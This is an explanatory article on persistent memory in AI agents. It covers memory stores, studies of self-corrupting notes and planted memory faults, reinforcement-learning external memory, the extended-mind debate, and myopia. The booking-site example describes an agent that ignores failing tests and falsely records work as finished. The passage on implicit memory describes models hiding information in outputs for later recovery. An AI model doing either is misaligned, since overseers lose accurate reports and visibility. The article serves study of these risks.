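# Persistent memory in AI systems: how present outputs become future inputs

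## How does a memory store turn a model's outputs into its later inputs?

Persistent memory is information that a model produces during one period of use and reads again during a later one. Most systems with such a memory run on large language models, which take in text and produce text in reply. Chat assistants use persistent memory to keep a user's preferences from one conversation to the next. Agents, which carry out longer tasks by calling other software step by step, use it to resume a project where they left off. In both cases, some of the model's output becomes part of its later input and so helps determine what it does then.

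A memory store lets a model's outputs affect its later inputs. Whether the model aims to produce these effects is a separate question, which depends on how its developers trained it.

### Weights, context and session

A language model's output depends on its weights and its context. The weights are numbers, billions of them in a large model, that are adjusted during training and hold what the model has learned about language and the world. The context is all the text the model can read when producing its next output: the developer's instructions, the conversation so far, and any documents the user has supplied. Changing the weights takes a lot of data and computing power. *Memento-Skills* (Memento-Team, 2026), a paper on an agent that builds its own library of skills, gives this as the reason most language-model agents run on frozen models, whose weights stay the same during use.

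A session is one self-contained run or conversation. Within a session, a chat assistant seems to remember earlier messages only because the software sends the conversation back to the model with each new message. When the session ends, the software clears the context. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, the guide to memory in its coding agent Claude Code, each session "begins with a fresh context window". If a user explains on Monday that a project's tests need a local database, the model has no trace of the explanation in a new session on Tuesday, because its weights did not change and its context is empty.

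A model usually carries information from one session to a later one through a memory store, which is storage outside the weights that the model can write to and read from. *From Storage to Experience* (Luo, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a survey of memory in language-model agents, distinguishes the whole store from the part that the software retrieves at a given moment. A store can grow almost without limit while the context has a fixed size, so most entries in a large store are outside the context most of the time.

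### The read, act and write cycle

Du (2026), in *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents*, another survey, describes the cycle with two formulas. At step *t* the system receives an input $x_t$, which may be a user's message or the result of a tool call, and the model produces an action $a_t$:

$$a_t = \pi_\theta\big(x_t,\ R(M_t, x_t)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the policy, the rule that turns what the model reads into what it does, and $\theta$ stands for the weights. $M_t$ is everything in the store at that moment. $R$ is the retrieval step, which picks out the entries that bear on the present input and places them in the context. (Du's version has a further term for the agent's current goals, which can count as part of the input.) The other formula gives the contents of the store at the next step:

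$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t,\ x_t,\ a_t,\ o_t,\ r_t)$$

The update $U$ takes the old store, the input, the action, the feedback $o_t$ from the environment (such as an error message) and any signal $r_t$ of how well the action went. $U$ usually does more than append a line. In the systems Du reviews, it may summarise entries, merge duplicates, settle contradictions or delete entries. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Memory in the Age of AI Agents*, split it into one operation that extracts candidate memories from recent events and another that integrates them into the existing store. They also point out that retrieval need not happen at every step. Some systems read the store once, when a task begins, and others read it repeatedly.

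Putting the update formula inside the action formula shows the path from one output to the next:

$$a_{t+1} = \pi_\theta\Big(x_{t+1},\ R\big(U(M_t, x_t, a_t, o_t, r_t),\ x_{t+1}\big)\Big)$$

The later action can now depend on the earlier action $a_t$, but only if $U$ keeps something of $a_t$ and $R$ retrieves it. A note that no search returns has no effect on behaviour.

The formulas also hold within a session, but they matter most between sessions, because within a session the context already carries recent outputs forward. If *t* counts sessions instead of steps, $M$ is the only term the system itself passes from one session to the next. The weights $\theta$ have no time index because they do not change in a frozen model.

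How the model behaves can change all the same. The effective policy is the behaviour of a frozen model given what its store now holds:

$$\pi_{M}(a \mid x) = \pi_\theta\big(a \mid x,\ R(M, x)\big)$$

The Memento-Team give a version of the effective policy for the case where retrieval is probabilistic. The probability of an action is the sum, over every entry in the store, of the probability of retrieving that entry times the probability that the model takes the action with that entry in its context. For example, a hypothetical customer-service agent has two notes on refunds, and the software retrieves note A with probability 0.8 and note B with probability 0.2. The model offers a refund 90% of the time with A in its context and 30% of the time with B, so the overall probability of a refund is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78. If the model then deletes note A while tidying its files, retrieval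 always returns B and the probability drops to 0.30, though the model's weights have not changed.

It follows that two copies of one model, with identical weights, can answer the same request differently. To predict what such a system will do, an observer needs the store as well as the weights and the input, and the Memento-Team accordingly treat the current situation and the current store together as the state of the system. (Whether the store therefore belongs to the agent or to the agent's surroundings is a further question.)

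### Kinds of store

Memory stores differ in who writes to them, who can change their contents, and what prompts the software to show the model an entry. The table lists four common kinds, which products often combine.

| Kind of store | Who writes an entry | Who can change it | What triggers a read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes the model writes | The model, while it works | The model, and whoever holds the files | The start of a session, or a request from the model |
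| User profile | Software that draws details from conversations, or the user by asking | The user, through settings or a correction; the software, as it updates the profile | The software's estimate that a detail is relevant |
| Searchable archive | The model, or a fixed rule | The model or rule that manages the archive | A search query |
| Retained transcripts | Software that records whatever happened | Usually nobody, apart from deletion | A search over past sessions, or wholesale inclusion in the context |

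Claude Code loads two kinds of persistent text into its sessions. The user writes an instruction file, and the model writes notes for itself about build commands, debugging or the user's preferences. Anthropic calls these notes auto memory, and the software loads the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of every session. The notes carry the model's outputs back to it as inputs. The instruction file ordinarily does not, because it is in the user's own words, although Claude Code also has a command that has the model draft this file.

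Anthropic also offers developers a general tool for notes. Anthropic's *Memory tool* explains that the model outputs a structured request to view, create, edit, delete or rename a file, and the developer's application carries out the request and returns the result as new input. Whenever a developer switches the tool on, Anthropic's servers add an instruction to the context telling the model to look at its memory directory before doing anything else, and warning it that its context might disappear at any moment. So the model reads and writes notes at least partly because it is instructed to.

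With a user profile, the model controls less of the process and the user sees less of it. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* describes a summary that the software keeps updating from past chats and other sources, and separate "saved memories" that the user asks for or the system saves on its own. The user can read the summary, correct it and delete items. But the summary may omit details that still influence responses, and choosing "Don't mention this again" leaves the underlying source in place. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that the system made from it. ChatGPT searches a user's history only when past context seems likely to improve the answer.

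Archives deal with the problem of size. A common design converts each entry into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so software can find the entries closest in meaning to a query. Du's example of a mixed design is MemGPT, which keeps a small main memory permanently in the context and a searchable record and archive behind it, and gives the model functions for adding to its memory and searching it. Search by similarity can miss the useful entry. In Du's example, a user asks "Why did that crash?" and the useful entry is the crash log from two sessions ago, but the sentence most similar to the question may be something else.

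Storing a transcript involves no selection or rewording. Luo and colleagues contrast this with "reflection", in which a model analyses a finished attempt and stores a critique or correction instead of the full record. Transcripts are bulky, and a growing history eventually exceeds any context window, but they keep details that a summary drops. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared raw records with the lessons that models distilled from them. They found the raw records competitive on several standard tests for agents, including simulated web shopping and household tasks.

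All four kinds need a way to decide what to store and what to retrieve. Du sorts the methods into fixed rules, instructions that let the model decide, and training that teaches the model to decide well.

### One note through three sessions

In a hypothetical example of this cycle, an agent builds a booking website over several sessions, using files like those Anthropic's tool provides.

In session one, the payment tests fail. After some trial and error, the agent discovers that the tests interfere with one another when run at the same time but pass when run one at a time. Before the session ends, it writes to its progress file: "Payment tests fail if run in parallel. Run them one at a time." The software then clears the context, which removes the failed runs, the error messages and the reasoning that led to the discovery, but the note stays in the file.

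Session two opens with an empty context and an instruction to check the memory directory. The agent reads the line in the file, runs the tests one at a time and sees them pass. So far, the memory has been useful. By the end of the session the file has grown long, so the agent tidies it and shortens the entry to "Payment tests are unreliable." This is a fair summary of what happened, but it omits the condition under which it was true.

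In session three, the agent changes the payment code and introduces a bug. The tests fail, but the agent has read that they are unreliable, so it ignores the failure and adds "Payments finished" to the progress file. There are now two false entries, the second based on the first. Correcting the remark about the tests in session four would not remove the record that the payment work is complete.

Researchers have observed each part of this sequence separately. Zhang and colleagues list three ways in which models spoil their own notes: they lose the conditions under which a lesson applies, lump unlike experiences together, and fit lessons too closely to a narrow run of cases. In their clearest test, GPT-5.4 could solve all 19 visual puzzles without any memory. It then wrote lessons from correct solutions to those same puzzles, revising the lessons after each one, and its accuracy fell to about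 54%. When it instead wrote its lessons from the whole set in a single pass, its accuracy did not fall. Both methods used the same material, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the drop. The researchers suggest that early mistakes compound because they serve as context for later rewrites.

*MemDoctor* (2026) tested how long errors last in a memory store by planting faults in the memory of a Qwen-based agent, across 20 scenes from a benchmark of long dialogues. At the end of the dialogue, 80% of the distorted values were still in the store, and the agent cited the tainted record in 97% of its wrong answers. Distortions raised the failure rate by 43 percentage points over a control without them. Because the errors were planted, these figures don't show how often an agent would make such errors on its own.

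Later observations do not always correct a false note. In *KEEPER*, Choi, Jeong and colleagues (2026) followed individual claims through the memory of an agent that rewrites a running summary after every action, and found wrong claims that persisted even though the agent's observations contradicted them. They examined one run of one agent on a single task, so the result shows only that this can happen. Their explanation is more general. Each version of the summary takes the previous version as an input, so a claim can recur because the model copied it. Agreement between successive versions is therefore weak evidence that the claim is true.

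*More Memory, Worse Agents* (2026) describes a cycle in which a faulty rule shapes an agent's later attempts, and the agent writes the fault into memory again, under another heading, when it draws new lessons from those attempts. Deleting the original rule therefore does not fully remove the fault, because the entries derived from it remain in the store. Maintenance can target those entries too, if someone can identify them.

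### Outputs that return without a store

Salem, Paverd and Abdelnabi (2026) argue in *Position* that a model's outputs can also become its later inputs without storage that a developer set up for the purpose. They use the term implicit memory for a model's ability to carry information between otherwise independent sessions by placing it in its outputs, which are stored in the outside world, and recovering it when those outputs come back as inputs.

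For this to happen, the model must eventually read its own outputs again, as it routinely does in ordinary work. A programmer asks an assistant for a function and a week later pastes the file into a new session to have it extended. One employee uses a model to write an email, and another uses the same model to summarise it. A support chatbot's reply ends up in a follow-up ticket, or a company files a model's report in a document collection that the model later searches. The person who brings the text back may not be the person who first asked for it. Salem and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to measure how common this is, but they cite an audit that found machine-generated material on 74.2% of 900,000 new web pages in April 2025. The audit measured how common such text is, but how much of it returns to the model that produced it is unknown.

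With implicit memory, the earlier output comes back through the input $x_{t+1}$ instead of the store $M_{t+1}$. Implicit memory is therefore append-only, meaning that a model can reliably add information to it but cannot reliably remove any. Suppose a model writes a report, adds a remark in the second version and removes it in the third. If someone later gives the model a copy without the remark, it cannot tell whether the copy is the first version or the third. A memory store avoids this problem because it has one current state, and a deletion changes that state.

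Meeting the necessary condition is not enough for implicit memory. A function that returns to a model in a later session affects what the model writes next, but so does any other text in the context, whoever wrote it. For implicit memory, the model must also put information into the text for later recovery, and then recover it. Salem and colleagues show that people can induce this through prompting or training, but write that current models "are not yet at this stage" of doing it spontaneously. They hypothesize that future systems might, because carrying information forward could help with tasks that stretch over many revisions.

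### Episode, reward and myopia

Reward is one of three terms from reinforcement learning that recur in the debate about what memory does to a system's aims. In reinforcement learning, a system acts and receives a score, the reward, and the training algorithm changes the model's weights to make high-reward behaviour more likely. The signal $r_t$ in Du's update formula can look like a reward, but when the model's weights are frozen it changes only what goes into the memory store.

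An episode is the stretch of activity that a training process treats as one unit and rewards, such as a game for a chess program or a single conversation or task for an assistant. Episodes and sessions often coincide, but a session ends when the software clears the context, while an episode ends when the training process stops adding up reward. A designer can therefore put several sessions into one episode. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) calls the usual arrangement, in which an agent receives a task, completes it and then resets, the "episodic contract". While the contract holds, a designer can judge the agent's safety from its current prompt and permissions. A memory store breaks the contract. The paper's examples include a saved credential that still grants access long after the user meant it to lapse, and a months-old summary that overrides fresh evidence because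 the search ranks it higher.

A myopic system does not aim at anything beyond a certain horizon, and writers use the term for two horizons, the step and the episode. A system that is myopic per step aims only at the reward for its present action, $r_t$, so it would not spend a step reading the instructions for a tool if the benefit came three steps later. A system that is myopic per episode aims at the total, $r_t + r_{t+1} + \dots + r_T$, where $T$ is the last step of the episode. It would read the instructions, and it would write itself a note to consult an hour later in the same episode, but it does not aim at anything that happens after step $T$.

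Such a system may still write to a store that outlasts the episode, because its instructions tell it to or because a user asks. Its notes will affect later sessions even if it doesn't intend them to. The store is a causal channel, a path by which a present output can affect a later input even if nothing rewards its use.

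## Does external memory belong to the AI agent or to its environment?

Researchers have classified external memory both as part of the agent and as part of its environment. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) treats a few bits of writable memory as a component of the agent. *The Act of Remembering* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) places the same kind of memory in the environment, which in reinforcement learning means everything the agent acts on and observes. The mathematics is the same in both papers, but the classification matters in practice. Whether an agent has modified itself, or whether an old safety test still applies to it, can depend on whether its memory counts as part of the agent.

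### A cart with one bit of memory

Both papers deal with partial observability, in which an agent's observations leave out something it needs to know. Peshkin and colleagues' main example is a cart on a track with five locations. The cart starts at an unloading point at the left end, drives to a loading point at the right end and returns to the start, where it earns a reward. It cannot observe whether it is carrying a load, so a location in the middle of the track looks the same on the way out as on the way back.

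A memoryless policy, which chooses each action from the present observation alone, cannot handle this well. If it moves right in the middle of the track, the cart reaches the loading point but never gets back, and if it moves left, the cart never reaches the loading point. A policy that picks a direction at random will finish, but only after a lot of wandering.

One writable bit solves the problem. At the unloading point, the cart sets the bit to 1 and drives right while the bit is 1. At the loading point, it clears the bit to 0 and drives left while the bit is 0, until it collects the reward. The policy is still memoryless, but its observation now includes the bit, which supplies the missing information about whether the cart is loaded. Peshkin and colleagues tried two learning algorithms on this track, running each 50 times. Most runs settled on the shortest possible trip, although a few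 found it and then lost it.

An agent can write to memory while it moves or take a separate step to write. If it does both at once, it needs a separate version of every move for every possible content of the memory. With $L$ bits, that multiplies the number of actions by $2^L$, which is 1,024 for ten bits. Separate write actions keep the list short, but each write delays the reward by a step. This lowers the reward's value because reinforcement learning usually multiplies a reward by a number below 1, written $\gamma$, for every step before it arrives. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 after the cart's eight moves counts as $0.9^8$, or about 0.43. Two extra steps for writing would lower that to about 0.35.

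Peshkin and colleagues' remedy is to leave memory-setting actions undiscounted, which fits their view that a write happens inside the agent. Leaving these actions undiscounted is accurate only if writing takes no time in the world. It is inaccurate for a support agent that keeps a customer waiting while it updates its notes.

### One product, two groupings

Toro Icarte and colleagues start from a standard partially observable problem, in which the environment has a hidden state $s$. When the agent takes action $a$, the environment moves to a new state $s'$ and gives a reward $r$ with probability $p(s', r \mid s, a)$, and the agent receives an observation $o'$ with probability $\omega(o' \mid s')$. They add an external memory $\langle M, W, \Gamma, \eta \rangle$, where $M$ is the set of possible contents, $W$ is the set of write actions, $\Gamma$ gives the probability of each new content $m'$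 after a write $w$, and $\eta$ gives the starting contents. A memory-augmented environment is the original environment plus this memory. At every step the agent observes a pair $(o, m)$ and chooses a pair $(a, w)$, one action for the world and one for the memory. $\Gamma$ corresponds to the update $U$ in the previous section. There is no retrieval step, because the agent always sees the whole memory.

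The probability of everything that happens in one step is then a product:

$$\underbrace{\pi(a,w\mid o,m)}_{\text{policy}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{\Gamma(m'\mid m,w,o,a,r,o')}_{\text{memory}}\;\cdot\;\underbrace{p(s',r\mid s,a)\;\omega(o'\mid s')}_{\text{original environment}}$$

Peshkin and colleagues in effect treat the memory as part of the agent, along with the policy, while Toro Icarte and colleagues group it with the original environment and leave only the policy in the agent. The cart takes the same actions with the same probabilities and earns the same rewards under either grouping, so no observation of its behaviour could settle which is correct.

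Treating the memory as part of the environment gives the agent an ordinary partially observable problem, as Toro Icarte and colleagues prove, so any standard learning algorithm can run on it unchanged. This view also makes it clear that the best memoryless policy with access to the memory is at least as good as the best one without it, since the agent can ignore the memory. Counting the memory as part of the agent makes it easier to state the goal, which is for the whole system to behave well in the original problem. Peshkin and colleagues use both views. They include the memory bits in the "entire agent", yet they call the method stigmergic, a term from the study of insects for activity whose results in the outside world prompt further activity.

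### Records of things that never happened

When an agent can write anything to its memory, training can reward it for writing something false, as Toro Icarte and colleagues show. In their gravity domain, an agent moves around a grid that contains a button and a cookie worth a reward of 1. A force pulls the agent down, so an attempt to move up moves it down 90% of the time. Pressing the button turns the force off or back on. The agent cannot observe the force, but one bit of memory is enough to record whether it is on.

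The agent can also set the bit to "off" without having touched the button. During training, the algorithm estimates the value of each combination of observation and memory, which is the discounted reward the agent can expect from there. Combinations that include "off" get high estimates, because an agent that really has switched off the force can walk straight to the cookie. Many algorithms judge an action partly by the estimated value of the situation it leads to, so they credit the agent for writing "off" too early, which moves it from a low-value combination to a high-value one. The force is still on, however, so the agent doesn't get the expected reward, and learning can become unstable.

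Toro Icarte and colleagues' solution is to restrict what the agent can write. Their O*k* memory is a buffer with room for *k* observations. At each step the agent decides only whether to save its current observation, and saving one pushes out the oldest. A variant, OA*k*, stores the agent's action along with the observation.

Neither of two standard learning algorithms, Q-learning and an actor-critic method that looked five steps ahead, consistently solved the gravity domain with a one-bit memory. A buffer for a single observation outperformed both the bit and a memory that automatically kept the most recent observation. A third algorithm, Sarsa(λ), has a setting for how much it judges an action by the rewards that actually followed rather than by estimates. When it relied entirely on actual rewards, it learned to use the bit, though not stably. It learned to use the buffers at all three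 settings tested.

Restricting the agent to true records does not fully remove the problem. In a smaller task, the agent must perform actions 1, 2 and 3 in that order to earn a reward of 1. Every situation looks the same, and the memory holds one past action that the agent chose to save. Under the best policy, starting with action 1 is worth $\gamma^2$, because the reward comes two steps later, and starting with action 2 is worth nothing, because the order is already wrong. But after action 2 the memory contains "2", just as it does on the successful route when the next action earns the reward. An algorithm that looks one step ahead therefore values starting with action 2 at $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.95$, that is 0.95, compared with 0.9025 for the correct start. In the experiment, Q-learning kept switching between a perfect policy and one that earned nothing. The entry "2" is true but misleading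 because it omits whether action 1 came first, much as the shortened note about unreliable payment tests left out information in the earlier booking website example.

A bigger memory does not guarantee a good result either. Toro Icarte and colleagues construct a two-step task in which an idealised learner with a binary memory ends up with a reward of 0.75, however many bits the memory has, although a reward of 1 is possible. With a buffer that holds one observation and action, the learner reaches 1 in this task but ends up with a poor policy in a different one.

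All of this requires a learner that updates its policy according to the value of its own writes. A frozen model that enters "Payments finished" too early makes a similar false record, but for other reasons. The remedy is the same whether the memory is labelled part of the agent or part of the environment, because in either case the designer changes $\Gamma$, the rule for what a write can do. Transcripts that the software records automatically protect language-model agents in a similar way, since the model cannot add an event that did not occur.

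### Memory that no designer added

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* (Martin, Mince and colleagues, 2026) studies cases in which the surroundings serve as memory without any write actions. It defines an artifact as an observation that guarantees an earlier, different observation. Its example is a reader who folds the corner of a page when she stops reading. When she sees the folded page, she knows she must have seen it unfolded earlier.

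Their main theorem is that a history containing an artifact has a redundant entry. Let $H$ be a record of $m$ observations and the actions between them. If one of the observations is an artifact of another, there is a record $H'$ with $m-1$ observations that is just as informative about the next observation, $O_{t+1}$. To prove it, they delete the earlier observation, $O_{t-k}$, and compare the two records:

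$$I(O_{t+1}; H) = I(O_{t+1}; H') + I(O_{t+1}; O_{t-k} \mid H')$$

Here $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one variable reveals about another. The last term is zero because the artifact is still in $H'$ and determines what the deleted observation was. The proof requires the artifact to determine both what the earlier observation was and when it occurred. A folded page ordinarily shows a reader where she stopped but not when, so the theorem covers fewer everyday cases than the example suggests.

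Martin and colleagues define an agent as externalising memory if no agent of the same design, with the same number of adjustable weights or fewer, performs as well in a copy of the environment without artifacts. Their experiments test a related condition, that an agent with artifacts does at least as well as a larger agent without them.

The test environment is a 13 × 13 grid with a hidden goal worth a reward of 1. The agent sees a patch of 24 × 24 pixels around its position, mostly faint noise that differs from cell to cell. In some versions the grid also shows a path. In one of these, the path is a gradually fading trail that the environment draws behind the agent. The table gives the average total reward over 30 random seeds for a simple linear learner at each of five sizes.

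| Weights per action | No path | Shortest path shown | Agent's own fading trail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 184 | 6,467 | 250 |
| 64 | 1,921 | 6,969 | 2,029 |
| 256 | 6,842 | 9,697 | 7,599 |
| 400 | 6,434 | 9,272 | 7,639 |
| 576 | 7,784 | 9,514 | 8,085 |

With the shortest path to the goal in view, the learner with 16 weights far outscored the learner with 64 weights and no path. Martin and colleagues take the difference of 48 weights as an upper limit on the memory that the path replaced. Agents with small neural networks also benefited from the path at nearly every size. But the path works more like a signpost than a memory, since the agent did not make it and it contains information the agent never had.

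The fading trail is the better test of memory, but its evidence is weaker. The condition holds only at 256 weights, where the learner with the trail scored 7,599 and the 400-weight learner without one scored 6,434. The 400-weight learner is a weak baseline because it did worse than the 256-weight learner without a trail. Compared with that 256-weight learner, the trail added about 757 points, roughly 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. The trail probably helps, since it raised the average score at all five sizes, and by a wide margin at 400 weights. The experiment does not establish that the trail replaces a measurable amount of capacity.

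The trail is a clear case of a causal channel. The learner earned reward only for reaching the goal, and it left the trail simply by moving. Martin and colleagues call this memory unintentional and leave open whether agents can learn to make useful artifacts on purpose.

### Otto's notebook

Philosophers have a parallel debate about people. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) argue that something in the world is part of a person's cognitive process if it does a job that we would readily call cognitive in the head. Their central case is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. Otto and Inga both hear about an exhibition and walk to the museum on 53rd Street, but Otto looks up the address in his notebook and Inga recalls it. Clark and Chalmers hold that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street before she recalled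 it, and that Otto believed it before he opened the notebook, because the stored information plays the same role for both.

Clark and Chalmers also describe a twin of Otto, physically identical to him, whose notebook wrongly says the Museum of Modern Art is on 51st Street. The twin walks to 51st Street, and on their view his belief differs from Otto's. Two copies of one language model with different memory stores are in the same position.

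Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case clear:

1. He rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting the notebook.
2. The information is directly available, without difficulty.
3. He automatically endorses what he finds there.
4. He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is in the notebook for that reason.

They consider the fourth debatable, since a person might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering. *Memento's Revenge*, Clark's later reply to critics, lists only versions of the other three.

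Gertler, one of the critics, distinguishes two claims. The first is that processing outside the brain can be part of a mind, as with a calculator that someone always carries and uses. The second is that particular beliefs can lie outside the brain. Gertler considers the second claim more contentious, and it is the one relevant to a file of notes.

According to Clark, the most common response to the argument is that Otto believes only that the address is in the notebook, and forms a belief about the street after he looks. Clark replies that nobody describes Inga as first believing that the address is in her memory. Otto uses his notebook as habitually as Inga uses her memory, so adding that step for Otto makes the explanation longer without improving it.

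Other critics point to differences in how the two kinds of memory work. Adams and Aizawa argue that marks on paper have meaning only by convention, whereas thoughts have meaning in their own right. They add that human memory follows regularities that notebooks do not share, such as better recall of the first and last items in a list. Clark replies that a person can reason with an imagined Venn diagram, whose meaning is also conventional, and that he never claimed the two kinds of memory work alike internally. His criterion is the role that stored information plays in guiding action. The strength of this reply depends on how far one accepts functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by its role. Someone who rejects functionalism has little reason to infer Otto's beliefs from his behaviour.

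Butler objects that the brain, not the notebook, always has the final say over what Otto does. Clark replies that if only the part with the final say counts, then Inga's long-term memory isn't part of her mind either, because it stores information but doesn't make decisions. This reply carries over well to AI systems, since no single block of weights chooses actions any more than a memory store does.

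### A store that other people can edit

By convention in reinforcement learning, the agent consists of whatever it controls completely, and everything else is its environment. A robot's motors therefore belong to the environment, even though they are part of its body, because the control software can send a command but cannot guarantee that the wheel will turn.

The convention places some of the memories that Toro Icarte and colleagues compare inside the agent and others outside it. A bit that the agent can set to any value is inside, while a buffer that accepts only real observations is outside because the agent cannot give it arbitrary contents. In the gravity domain, the agent learned better with the buffer, even though it had less control over it.

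A store that a user or operator can also edit falls outside the agent as well, since someone may change its contents between sessions. That covers most memory in commercial products, including ChatGPT's user summaries and Claude Code's notes. But the convention gives an odd result if applied strictly. A frozen model's weights would also count as environment, because the model cannot change them and its developer can. Other people's power to edit something therefore cannot be enough to exclude it from the agent. A surgeon could alter the brain of Inga, in Clark and Chalmers' example, but her memories are still hers.

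Clark and Chalmers' features lead to a less uniform answer. Suppose a shop's support agent notes that refunds up to £100 need no approval, and its manager later changes the figure in the file to £50. If the software loads the file at the start of every session, the agent always consults the notes and has direct access to them. An archive that the model searches only occasionally would meet both conditions less well. Whether the agent automatically endorses what it reads depends on the model. The agent in the *MemDoctor* experiments cited planted errors in nearly all its wrong answers, which suggests it did little checking.

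Past endorsement is the difficult criterion, because the agent never endorsed £50. Clark and Chalmers raise the case of a notebook that someone has tampered with, but decline to give a general answer. If past endorsement doesn't matter, the agent's "belief" changes when the manager saves the file. If it does matter, the file holds both the agent's own entries and entries that are only messages to it, so a record of who wrote each line becomes important.

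Sterelny's objection to Clark and Chalmers applies most strongly to a memory store with several editors. He argues that notebooks exist in a shared space where other people may deceive or sabotage, so people check information from outside more carefully than information from within. Clark accepts the danger but replies that people do not check everything they perceive so carefully, and that where they don't, an outside resource could still count as part of the mind. Whether a shared store belongs to the agent therefore depends partly on security. Training a model to verify its notes against other evidence helps guard against tampering, but it also weakens the automatic endorsement that made Otto's notebook part of Otto, which makes the model's memory more like outside testimony.

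### What depends on the label

Whether we label external memory part of the agent or part of its environment changes the meaning of rules and claims about "the agent". The label doesn't change how likely the system is to take each action or who can edit the store. It also doesn't determine whether training rewards a given write, which depends on episode length.

The distinction matters most clearly for rules against self-modification. If the memory store is part of the agent, every saved note modifies the agent, so such a rule would forbid it to record even a user's preferred language. If the store is part of the environment, the same rule would let the agent rewrite the standing instructions that shape all its later sessions. Rule-makers probably want neither result, and they can avoid both by naming the files the agent may change and the kinds of change that need approval.

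Whether memory counts as part of the agent also determines what persists. On the narrow view, the agent is the frozen model, which is the same in every session and for every customer. On the wide view, each agent has its own history, so two customers who start with identical copies have different agents a month later. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto himself extends into his notebook, and that interfering with it may sometimes be as serious as interfering with him. They assume a person who can be harmed, so their argument alone does not show that deleting a model's notes wrongs anyone.

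The narrow view, that the agent is the model alone, can mislead evaluators. Tests with an empty memory store may not show how the model behaves after a customer has used it for six months and it has accumulated notes. If the agent includes its memory, these tests evaluate a different agent from the one the customer has, and the difference grows with each note, whereas if the agent is the model alone, they evaluate the right agent under conditions that no longer hold. Either way, testers need to run the model with stores like those it will have in use and report what the stores contained.

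## Does writing its own memory make a system aim beyond the present session?

A system with a memory store can affect its own later sessions, but the store alone does not give it aims that reach past the present session. Whether it has such aims depends largely on which rewards the developers used to reinforce which outputs. Unless the text says otherwise, "myopic" in this section means having no aims beyond the present session.

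### Notes that only a later session can use

Most of what a model writes has an immediate use. An answer informs the user, and a tool call returns a result that the model needs for its next step. A note at the end of a session can help only in later sessions. When the agent in the booking website example wrote "Payment tests fail if run in parallel", it had already got the tests to pass, so the note could not improve anything in session one. If the agent had a reason to write it, the reason was to help in a later session.

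Developers' instructions often state that reason. *Is this machine playing?* (2026) gives an agent two memory files, one for events and one for general facts, and tells it to write notes that will "guide future behavior". The agent is told to imagine its future self reading the file, to leave out dates, references to particular sessions and anything else that will be out of date by then, and to include code only if it is likely to help. To follow these instructions well, the agent has to predict what will still be true next time and what information the reader will lack. Choosing the most useful note for a later session looks a lot like aiming at that session.

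With the memory store, sessions are also no longer independent, because a later context can contain something the model wrote earlier. A person who leaves running shoes by the door at night to make a morning run more likely is looking ahead, and a model that writes itself a reminder seems to be doing the same.

### Independence as a definition of myopia

In an online discussion of myopia in language models, one participant proposed defining it as independence. Under the usual definition, a myopic model is optimized only to predict the next token (a piece of a word), while a non-myopic model would accept a worse prediction now for better predictions later in the passage. The participant argued that for an ideal predictor there is no difference between the two.

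Language models first learn by predicting text that already exists. Their developers score the predictions with a proper loss, a penalty that is lowest on average when the predicted probabilities match the true ones. Suppose half of all passages begin with the word A, which the same word always follows, and half begin with B, after which the next word is hard to guess. A predictor that wanted an easy second word might put 90% on A. But the passages are already written, so its prediction doesn't make A any more common. With the usual logarithmic penalty, its average loss on the first word rises from 0.69 to 1.20, and the second word is as hard to predict as before. The best forecast of the whole passage is the best forecast of each word in turn:

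$$P(X_1, X_2) = P(X_1)\,P(X_2 \mid X_1)$$

Real models have limited capacity, so they depart from this ideal. The post *How LLMs are and are not myopic* explains that training adjusts a model's early computations partly to help predict later tokens, even though the model gives up some accuracy on the next token. This looking ahead stays within one text and doesn't extend to another session.

The participant considered non-myopia across episodes a clearer idea. Designers assume that a model's completions are independent of one another, given the training data and the prompt, and a model that is non-myopic across episodes violates this assumption. With $C_1$ and $C_2$ for the completions in two sessions, $X_2$ for the prompt in the second and $D$ for the training data that fixed the weights, the assumption is:

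$$P(C_2 \mid X_2, D, C_1) = P(C_2 \mid X_2, D)$$

When the model helped write the prompt, whether the equation holds depends on what counts as the prompt. If $X_2$ is the whole context, including any notes, the equation holds for every frozen model, because the weights and the context fix the probability of each output no matter who wrote the context. It would hold even for a model that carefully worded a note to steer its successor. If $X_2$ is only what the user typed, the equation fails whenever a note changes the answer. But it would also fail if a simple script copied the last line of every answer into a file that the model later read, and nobody would say that the script aims at anything.

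Either way, the definition does not separate systems that write in order to affect later sessions from systems that merely do affect them. It does identify a property that matters to evaluators, because sessions that share a store are not independent trials. *IID vs Myopia*, a post whose title refers to the assumption that data points are independent and identically distributed, draws the missing distinction between not remembering the past and not looking ahead. An agent that reads old notes but gives no thought to the next session is myopic even though it has a memory. An agent can also look ahead without a memory, for example by emailing a customer today to win an order next month.

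### Gains that exist and gains that training rewards

The case for "no" is that memory lets a system affect later sessions but does not in itself give it an incentive to do so. Nearly everything an agent does has lasting effects, and most of these, like the fading trail in the grid experiments, played no part in its training.

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) study algorithms that change the distribution of their own inputs. A news recommender scored on how well it predicts clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away readers who are hard to predict. Its designers want only the better predictions.

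They describe an incentive in three ways:

- An incentive for a behaviour is **present** if the behaviour would improve performance.
- It is **revealed** to a learner if the learner, with enough capacity and training, would learn the behaviour at a rate above chance. Otherwise the incentive is hidden.
- It is **pursued** if the learner actually performs the behaviour.

The recommender has an incentive to drive readers away if some kinds of reader are easier to predict than others. This incentive can stay hidden if the training algorithm never accounts for how recommendations affect who comes back. Even if training reveals it, the recommender may not act on it, because learning which articles drive people away may be too hard.

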